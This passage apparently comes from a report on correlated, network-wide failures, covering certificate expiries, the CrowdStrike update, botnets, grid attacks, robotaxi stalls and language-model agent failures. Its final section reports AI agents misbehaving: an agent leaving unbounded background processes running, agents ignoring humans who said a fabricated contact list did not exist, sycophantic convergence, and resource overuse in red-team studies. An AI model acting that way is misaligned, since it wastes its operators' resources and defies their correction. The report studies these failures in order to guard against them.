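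Google (2025) announced on 11 March that it had found the cause, without naming it, and declared the problem fixed on 17 March. Owners who had tried a factory reset had to wait for a new version of the phone app, which reached the last of them on 20 March. Resetting is reasonable when one device misbehaves, but here it slowed recovery. More certificate expiries like this one are probably coming. In *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration*, McAllister (2025) writes that many consumer device makers issue each device one long-lived certificate as standard practice. His employer, DigiCert, sells certificate services and so benefits from concern about expiry, but the practice is easy to understand in products that makers sell cheaply and rarely service.

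A cyberattack on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of the satellite company Viasat. The modems were spread across Europe, but all were on one section of the KA-SAT network, and the attackers had reached the system that managed that section. Viasat said the satellite was unharmed and a factory reset could restore the modems, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was often the quickest way to get customers back online.

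Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines, was among those cut off. It lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, which had a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating under their own controls, so the grid lost no power. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reports that Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of them by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack. Many wind farms had no second link. A spare modem on the same network would not have helped, but some farms restored contact by switching to mobile networks.

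### The CrowdStrike update

Companies build update systems to reach every device quickly, so a faulty update also spreads quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new threat-detection rules that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then they had affected 8.5 million machines, an average of about 1,800 a second. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*), but large organisations depended on many of the affected machines.

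CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, when the installed software supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for a value there. When one of the new rules required a particular value in that field, the software read past the end of its list. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer.

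Several safeguards missed the error for related reasons. The program that checked new rules was also built to expect 21 values, and the test rules accepted anything in the last field. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked, but none of them had used that field, so CrowdStrike could not tell from them whether it worked.

CrowdStrike already released the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it treated detection rules as configuration data, which had to arrive quickly to be useful against new attacks. Customers on an older version could therefore receive the faulty rules at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the rules in stages too.

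Withdrawing the rules did not repair machines that had already crashed. At first, staff had to fix each one by hand, in person, and about 99% of the computers were back online by 29 July. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to look for effects on 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruptions at 759. Of the 1,098 services that dropped out, 239 directly supported patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours. The external scans could not show whether staff had workarounds or whether patients were harmed.

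### Security flaws as a common cause

A security flaw can also stop many devices, but an attacker decides when. Devices of the same model usually have the same flaws, so an attacker who can take over one can often take over the others.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 grew by hijacking cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Its operators gained control of about 600,000 devices within a few months, according to *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018). They used the devices to flood servers with traffic, and in October 2016 one of these floods hit Dyn, a company that handled DNS for many large websites. Twitter and Netflix became hard to reach although their own servers were working, much as DynamoDB did nine years later.

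On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, though the farms kept generating. The attackers' access would also have let them interrupt generation, but CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

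The farms had different owners and locations but similar weaknesses. Each used the same make of firewall, with remote access that required no second proof of identity. Much of the equipment behind it still had factory logins. CERT Polska also notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them. At some farms, staff had set a different password on the computer that displays the state of the substation. The attackers failed to get into those computers and did not damage them. The sample is small, but it indicates that even one difference between sites can limit the damage.

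The attackers also targeted a large heat and power plant, where security software blocked them, and a smaller one that supplies heat to 50,000 people. They briefly stopped a turbine at the smaller plant, though its customers did not lose heat. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) attributes the stoppage partly to a private mobile network that let any connected device communicate with any other. A survey found the same configuration at many other Polish organisations.

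Investigators disagree about who was responsible for the attack. CERT Polska points to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute it with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Could hijacked appliances black out a grid?

Many air conditioners and water heaters are now online, and they use far more electricity than the cameras and routers that Mirai infected. An attacker who controlled enough of them could suddenly change the demand on a power grid. Dabrowski and colleagues (2017) and Soltan and colleagues simulated such attacks and concluded that they could cause large blackouts.

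Soltan and colleagues found that a sudden 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator in a small model of the western US grid. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1% led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. They estimated that the first attack would take 90,000 one-kilowatt air conditioners and the second 210,000.

The first estimate is for a small model grid. If 90 megawatts is 30% of its demand, the total is only about 300 megawatts. On a grid with a demand of 30 gigawatts, a 30% rise would take nine million air conditioners. The Polish result is hard to believe as it stands, because demand forecasts are often wrong by 1% or so, and a grid that collapsed after a 1% rise in demand would collapse regularly.

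Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid that included more of the grid's protections. The table is based on their comparison.

| Assumption | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for frequency tests | Up to 9 nodes | More than 5,000 nodes |
| Grid for line overloads | Polish grid, 3,120 nodes | The same grid as for frequency |
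| Load shedding when frequency falls | Left out | Included |
| Time before protection disconnects an overloaded line | Left out | Depends on the size of the overload |
| Frequency and line flows | Simulated separately | Simulated together |

Load shedding makes the largest difference because it acts before the generators disconnect to protect themselves. In a model without it, the generators disconnect first and the grid collapses. The time delays also matter, because a line that can carry an overload for a while may return to its limits as other equipment responds. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2017 study had a different gap, because it did not calculate frequency separately at each point on the grid and so could not show a grid splitting into parts.

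With these protections in place, the original attacks caused no blackout. Huang and colleagues then tried stronger ones, including repeatedly switching devices on and off to make demand swing. Even attacks using more than eight million air conditioners did not black out the whole grid, but they split it into separate islands, each less able to withstand another fault, or cut power to some customers.

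The data-centre loss of July 2026 offers a rough check. It removed about 3,800 megawatts of demand, as much as switching off 3.8 million one-kilowatt air conditioners, and frequency on the eastern US grid rose by less than 0.1 Hz. A smaller grid would react much more strongly. By the earlier rate-of-change formula, the same loss would initially raise frequency on the 30-gigawatt example grid by about 0.8 Hz per second.

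Huang and colleagues have the better model, but their result depends on protection working as they modelled it. In Iberia, load shedding worked as designed but still raised the voltage, and many plants had settings that did not follow the rules. *MaDIoT 2.0*, in which Cardenas revisits the question with Shekari and Beyah, challenges the assumption that existing protection would prevent large-scale harm and argues that a better-informed attacker could do more damage. It still looks difficult to black out a whole large grid with appliances alone, but local outages and deliberate load shedding are much more plausible.

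A thermostat maker that mistakenly sent the same command to eight million homes could have the same effect on the grid as a botnet of that size, because the grid responds to how much demand changes and how fast, whatever the reason.

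## Failures of robotaxi and drone fleets

Robotaxis depend on central services much as smart-home devices do, but a robotaxi waiting for a response may be stopped in the middle of a junction. Fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan had this kind of problem three times between December 2025 and July 2026. The first incident is the best documented, because a state regulator asked the operator for figures and the city compiled its own.

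### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account of the outage, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

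Sometimes, though, a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go. The person who answers sends advice rather than steering the car, and the car waits until the advice arrives. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, hundreds of cars with the same rule reached dark traffic signals within a few hours, so their requests came in together, just as the data centres in Virginia had reacted together.

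The table combines times from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on the city's emergency service records.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
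| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking firefighters on Grant Avenue, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
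| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports of driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is about two stops per car, though some accounts, including a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, according to a Waymo spokesman cited in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The 1,593 stops also include cars held up by ordinary congestion, so not all of them happened at dark signals.

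The duration of the stops is less clear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo published the number three weeks later, but not the durations. The city's records contain only individual cases, such as the ambulance and a public-transport vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline. The calls lasted five minutes on average and the longest took 53 minutes, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

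The backlog doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way at 2:20, when by Waymo's account its fleet was having no notable trouble with dark signals. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because cars that had already stopped still needed an answer or a tow. Waymo could have suspended the service earlier, but a manager told the city's supervisors that the company wanted passengers to reach their destinations, as The Voice of San Francisco reports, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

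### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how fast staff answered them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 30 staff members who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once every 40 minutes. The fleet then makes 20 requests a minute, and staff answer almost immediately.

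In a blackout, each moving car asks every 10 minutes. Now 80 requests arrive per minute, and the queue starts to grow by 20 cars a minute. After five minutes about 80 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits about 1.3 minutes. Growth then slows, because a waiting car makes no new requests. The queue levels off when the cars that are still moving produce exactly as many requests as staff can answer. The wait is then

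W = N / c − T

where N is the number of cars, c the number of requests that staff answer per minute, and T the minutes that a car drives between requests. (If the result is negative, staff can keep up and there is no lasting queue.) Here the wait is 800/60 − 10, or 3.3 minutes, and 200 cars are standing still at any moment. Small changes make it much worse.

| Change to the example | Wait (minutes) | Cars waiting |
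|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 200 |
| Each answer takes 40 seconds instead of 30 | 7.8 | 350 |
| Each car asks every 5 minutes instead of 10 | 8.3 | 500 |
| Twice as many cars, same staff | 16.7 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many cars and twice the staff | 3.3 | 400 |

The second row is worrying because an assistant probably needs longer to judge a crowded junction than an empty one. Slow answers leave more cars standing at junctions, which crowds them further. In principle this loop could sustain itself like a metastable failure, although nothing Waymo or the city has published shows that it did.

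The order in which staff answer robotaxis also matters. If three robotaxis are lined up and staff answer the last one first, it still cannot move because the two in front are blocking it. Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others in images from the blackout. Smith suspects that the industry manages such queues poorly, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent.

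In March 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. A manager said Waymo could add more when demand rose. Its main technical fix now lets it mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the example, returning to one request every 40 minutes would remove the queue. A second fix alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should help them act before the queue grows long.

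### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

If Waymo's account is right, its cars could reach remote assistance but had to wait for it. In Wuhan, the cars probably lost their connection altogether.

Robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, malfunctioned and stopped on roads in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving calls about cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the stopped cars.

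Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes one passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the passenger got a response through the in-car emergency system, and a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

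There is no official finding on the cause. The police statement gave a preliminary judgement of system failure. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of an investigation. But neither the government nor Baidu had explained the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu still had not explained it by early September, according to FintecDaily's report on the service's return, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

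The limited evidence points to a failure in the link between the cars and Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication breakdown was more likely than the driving software to have caused so many simultaneous stops. Customer service also told another passenger that the network had failed. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud and therefore followed a rule to stop where they were. However, a bug in the cars' shared software could have looked much the same to people on the street.

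If the communication explanation is correct, the problem was that all the cars depended on the same link. Each car may still have followed a reasonable rule, because a car that cannot call for help should be cautious about driving on.

### San Francisco again, 4 July 2026

On the evening of 4 July, large crowds came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the parkland at the bridge's southern end. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

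An electric car in a traffic jam uses little energy for driving, but its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep drawing power. A car with 6 kilowatt-hours left would last three hours if these systems drew 2 kilowatts (both numbers are invented). Normally a car with a low battery would drive to a depot to charge, but that evening the roads out were full. Each car that ran out of charge blocked the cars behind it, which then waited longer and used more of their own charge.

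Many people in the area lost phone service, which may have cut some cars off from remote assistance, but Waymo mentioned only "extreme traffic congestion". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, told ABC7 that even with a working connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

It is hard to tell how much the robotaxis added to the jam. Daniel Lurie, the city's mayor, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the robotaxis had blocked key streets and ultimately brought traffic to a standstill. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Uber also blamed Waymo, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. The crowds and the closed bridge would have caused a bad jam anyway. Press accounts of the stalled cars rely mostly on witnesses and videos, so the number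 of cars is also less certain than in December.

Waymo had by then updated its cars to handle blackouts better, but the update could not help much here because traffic had trapped the cars.

### When stopping is not a safe state

A single robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed can usually stop without causing much harm, because other traffic can go round it. The harm grows with the number of stopped cars. If an ambulance has to cross ten junctions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, it has about a 10% chance of meeting at least one blocked junction. If the chance for each junction is 10%, that rises to about 65%. The driver may find a way round one blocked junction, but a blackout concentrates stopped cars in the same districts, which leaves fewer ways round.

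As with protection devices on a power grid, a unit that responds cautiously can harm everyone else. A stopped car also takes up the space that another car would need to pull over.

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls a car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum requirement to this concept. A level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without human help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. Zhu likewise said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over.

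Pulling over can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A car can move aside safely only if it can detect what is around and beneath it, and a congested street may have no free space at the kerb. So probably no single fallback is best in every situation. An operator could still avoid sending more cars into an area where many have already stopped.

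Failing safely is harder for drones than for robotaxis because drones cannot stay stopped in the air for long. Landing is a sensible safe state over an empty field, but over water it usually means losing the drone. In July 2023, the operator of a light show over Melbourne's Docklands lost 427 of its 500 drones, many of them in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind had exceeded the drones' limits. This was a common-cause failure, since drones of the same type were flying in the same wind.

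Warehouse robots can generally stop without endangering anyone, but they work close together in a confined space. In July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and a fire broke out. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots run on, but the company had to halt the whole site for a time.

### The crash record and the critics

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. By the company's own figures, its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do. The three incidents don't contradict this, because crash statistics don't count an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car, and one bad evening hardly changes an average over millions of miles. The fleet can therefore be safer than human drivers on most days and still be a hazard in an emergency. The city's records do not show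 whether the 40-minute delay harmed a patient.

Waymo also points to large events that its fleet handled well, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the cars could have avoided the December jams if they had not needed human confirmation to proceed. This is plausible for most junctions. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop. But with fewer checks, a person is less likely to correct a car that misjudges a junction.

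The critics are more concerned about larger emergencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. Both want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. The queue example supports this, because doubling the fleet without adding staff made the wait five times as long. An earthquake could also combine the problems of all three incidents by knocking out traffic signals, cutting phone service and blocking the roads out.

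Waymo's hotline was already slow before the blackout, which the company described in its filing as a "novel challenge". On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How regulators responded

After the Wuhan incident, three Chinese national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and called for local safety reviews, and the authorities suspended new permits for the whole industry. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials and insiders. The review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan around the beginning of August, mainly in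 outlying districts.

The 凤凰网科技 commentary also reports that a draft of a mandatory national standard was completed on 16 June. The draft would require a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This directly addresses the suspected cause in Wuhan, but its effect will depend on whether regulators accept stopping in a traffic lane as a reasonable response.

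California had faced a milder problem in August 2023, when Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. At the time, California could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

Under AB 1777, a 2024 state law, operators must staff a phone line from 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The gridlock of 4 July happened three days after this requirement took effect. The law also lets responders set an emergency geofence, marking out an area that driverless cars must avoid. Both measures would have helped somewhat in December, but a quick answer is of limited use if the person who answers cannot get the car to move, and a geofence is better at keeping cars out than at removing those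 already stuck inside.

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself, so it has asked the state for more regulation. SFMTA wants operators to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them in exercises with local agencies. It also wants data on the number, duration and location of stops, which would show planners where stopped cars are most likely to block a fire station or an evacuation route. Waymo argued in its January filing that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. After 4 July, Lurie called on companies to prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them at those events.

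In May 2026, there was still no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). In late July, Lurie backed a proposal in Congress that covers autonomous vehicles' encounters with first responders, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

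## What language-model agents change

A robotaxi's driving software learned from data, but its operator still decides what the car may do and which support centre it calls. Language-model agents often have more freedom. An agent combines a language model, which generates text, with software that turns some of the text into actions, such as sending an email or running a program. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and plans again.

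A protective relay also measures and acts, but it differs from an agent in five ways that affect network failures.

| | Protective relay | Language-model agent | Effect on network failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Same response every time | Varies between runs, and changes with the model, instructions and memory | Perhaps fewer simultaneous reactions, but less predictable ones |
| Threshold | A number that an engineer can look up | None | More likely, because planners cannot check it in advance |
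| Messages | Fixed fields | Often free text | More likely |
| Connections | An engineer sets them up | The agent can add its own | More likely |
| Shared design | Units of one type share settings | One model may run agents with different jobs at different companies | More likely, and across more kinds of system |

### Behaviour without a fixed threshold

An agent may handle the same task differently on each run, unlike a relay with a limit of 435 kilovolts, which trips at that voltage every time. Xing and Lin give several reasons for this variation, including randomness in how models generate text, vague instructions, and tools such as search engines whose results change.

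More capable models can still succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 75.2% all three times. It therefore had mixed results on about one task in six, compared with one in ten for the earlier, less capable Claude Opus 4.6.

Variation can protect a network, which is why Germany staggered the cut-off frequencies of its older inverters. Agents that respond slightly differently to the same signal might act at different times without anyone arranging it, but relying on this would be unwise. Their responses probably differ most when the right action is unclear, so an obvious signal, such as a sharp drop in the price of electricity, may get the same response from every agent.

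The lack of a fixed threshold is a clearer disadvantage of agents. A planner who knew the data centres' counter setting and the power line's reclosing sequence could have worked out in advance that sites in Virginia would leave the grid at the third dip. With agents, the planner can only run trials and estimate. If an agent keeps a site connected in all of 300 trials, the true disconnection rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing agents one at a time would also not show whether many would disconnect during the same event.

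On the other hand, an agent might avoid some failures that a threshold causes. A language model is far too slow to react to a 42-millisecond dip, but the counters in Virginia took almost 16 seconds to reach three. In that time, an agent could in principle have recognised the dips as a line reclosing and kept the site on the grid.

### What gets lost between agents

Research on failures between agents usually starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 1,642 records of teams of agents working on tasks such as programming. The teams came from seven frameworks, software packages that give agents roles such as programmer and tester. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the framework.

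With the help of six human experts, Cemri and colleagues defined 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Faults in system design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of results 23.5%. Misalignment includes cases where an agent leaves out information another needs, or guesses when it should have asked. The agents ran on older language models, but redesigning the teams raised the teams' success rates without changing the models. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures.

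Work with newer models partly supports them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares single coding agents with pairs of agents that split a change in half, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. In 92% of single-agent failures, the code did not do what the tests required. Among the pairs' failures on one class of tasks, 58% were emergent in the strict sense, because each half passed its own tests but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests.

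In 98% of these cases, the program that merges the two halves reported a conflict, so someone could have noticed the problem before using the code. The owners of two devices whose actions conflict on a power grid get no comparable warning.

A second opinion can also create new failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies Cemri and colleagues' categories to more than 1,600 failed runs, some of them by agents that could consult a stronger model. On a programming benchmark, consultations the agents did not choose added many failures in which they ignored the advice. Agents ignored advice much less often on a second benchmark.

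*EAIR* (2026) re-examines 100 of the 2025 records, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor. In a pattern that recurred across frameworks, an agent's error or doubt was no longer visible after it handed over its work, and the next agent treated the result as established fact or a completed step. The audit shows how a newer model interprets old failures, but does not measure how often newer agents fail this way.

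Agents can easily lose such information when they communicate in free text. Many SCADA protocols attach a quality flag to each reading, so the receiver can tell when a measurement is doubtful. Free text has no required field for doubt, so an agent can leave it out. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company chatbot passes on a travel request without the departure airport or the class of ticket. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to complete a form, the empty fields would stop the booking. Even with a form, however, two companies' agents may mean different things by "deadline".

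Reid and colleagues also describe a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, which the others treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This resembles a smart-home chain in which one device triggers another by changing the room, except that the agents affected each other through a shared folder.

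### Two agents that talked for nine days

An engineer decides which breaker a relay controls, but an agent with access to a computer can create new connections while it works. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, a chat service, permanent storage, and the ability to run any program and edit their own instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

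In one test, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

The researchers caused this loop on purpose. They got the idea from an earlier exchange that had looked like a loop until they found that a person was prompting the agents every few messages. The loop was also slow, at fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. In branching-process terms, each message caused exactly one more, so λ was 1. If a third agent had joined with the same instruction to answer every message from the others, each message would have caused two replies, and the number of messages would have doubled each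 round until the service reached capacity or the budget ran out. An instruction that does little harm with two agents may overload a network with three.

Another test in the study produced a smaller loop that nobody had asked for. A researcher told Ash to monitor a file for changes and to write the time of each check into the same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that it would waste resources and create programs that were hard to stop, but it left the first two running.

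Shapira and colleagues expected the agents to schedule their own work, but the agents mostly asked people for detailed instructions, and software bugs prevented many scheduled tasks from running. The study shows that agents can make lasting connections by themselves, but not how often they would do so in normal use.

Newer models can also generate needless traffic. In one run from *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that share computer tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash used up its permitted steps by repeatedly checking another agent's status. The Netgear routers similarly kept querying the University of Wisconsin's time server. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro delegated work and then waited too long. These are single examples, chosen to illustrate each model's typical failures.

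### One model behind many agents

Relay makers also reuse designs, but a relay's design stays within one type of equipment. The same language model may schedule maintenance for a water company, bid in an electricity market and answer questions from grid operators. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that shared models create routes for cascades that do not appear on a map of physical connections. Two utilities with no cable or pipe in common could make the same mistake on the same day, for instance after an update to the model they both use.

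Models from different companies also make many of the same errors. Reid and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The study used test questions, so the rate for actions in the physical world may be higher or lower.

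Shared errors undermine redundancy, as they did for the two pumps with the same faulty controller. Suppose five agents vote on an action and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If a fifth of each agent's errors come from a flaw that all five share, all five agents are wrong together 1% of the time, and the majority is wrong about nine times as often as with independent errors.

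Discussion before the vote can make this worse. Companies train language models to be agreeable to users. In experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, models shifted towards the answer that other agents seemed to favour, even when it was wrong. Each agent that gives way makes the apparent majority larger, which makes it harder for the next agent to resist. Using different models helps only to a degree. The agents in AI Village came from several companies and still spent four days on the invented list.

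The kind of error also depends on the model. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), more than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures came from leaving out a required action. DeepSeek-V3.2 omitted fewer actions but more often chose the wrong one or repeated one. Each model's mix of failures was stable to within two or three percentage points. If this holds outside the benchmark, a fleet that runs on one model will tend towards one kind of mistake. Its failures would then be more correlated, but its operator would also have a better idea of what to look for.

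### Agents that compete for a limited resource

Agents that share a resource can affect one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of requests to an online service. Each agent has a reason to use the service freely and no reason to save requests, so the allowance runs out early and every agent stops, including those that used little.

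In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues that Reid and colleagues describe, groups of language models shared a resource that renews itself unless they take too much, such as the fish in a lake. With neutral instructions, the models used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. Agents that notice others taking too much may take more themselves, which speeds up the collapse. Because the models were older, the result is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how current agents would behave.

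Electricity at the cheapest hour is a similar resource. Suppose 1,000 home agents each need to charge a car for one hour at 7 kilowatts, and five hours of the night have nearly the same price. If the agents choose among those hours at random, demand is about 1.4 megawatts in each. If they all choose the cheapest hour, demand in that hour is 7 megawatts. If its price goes up and all the agents move to the next cheapest hour, the peak moves with them. A default schedule caused the same problem with the smart thermostats, whereas these agents would cause it by each making a sensible choice from the same information.

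*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding of this kind in a set of smart-grid scenarios, along with trading agents that keep prices high without any agreement. There is some evidence from ordinary software that prices can stay high this way. Reid and colleagues cite a study which found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms were not language models and had no communication channel, but they could observe one another's prices, much as inverters measure a shared voltage.

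### How little of the evidence is physical

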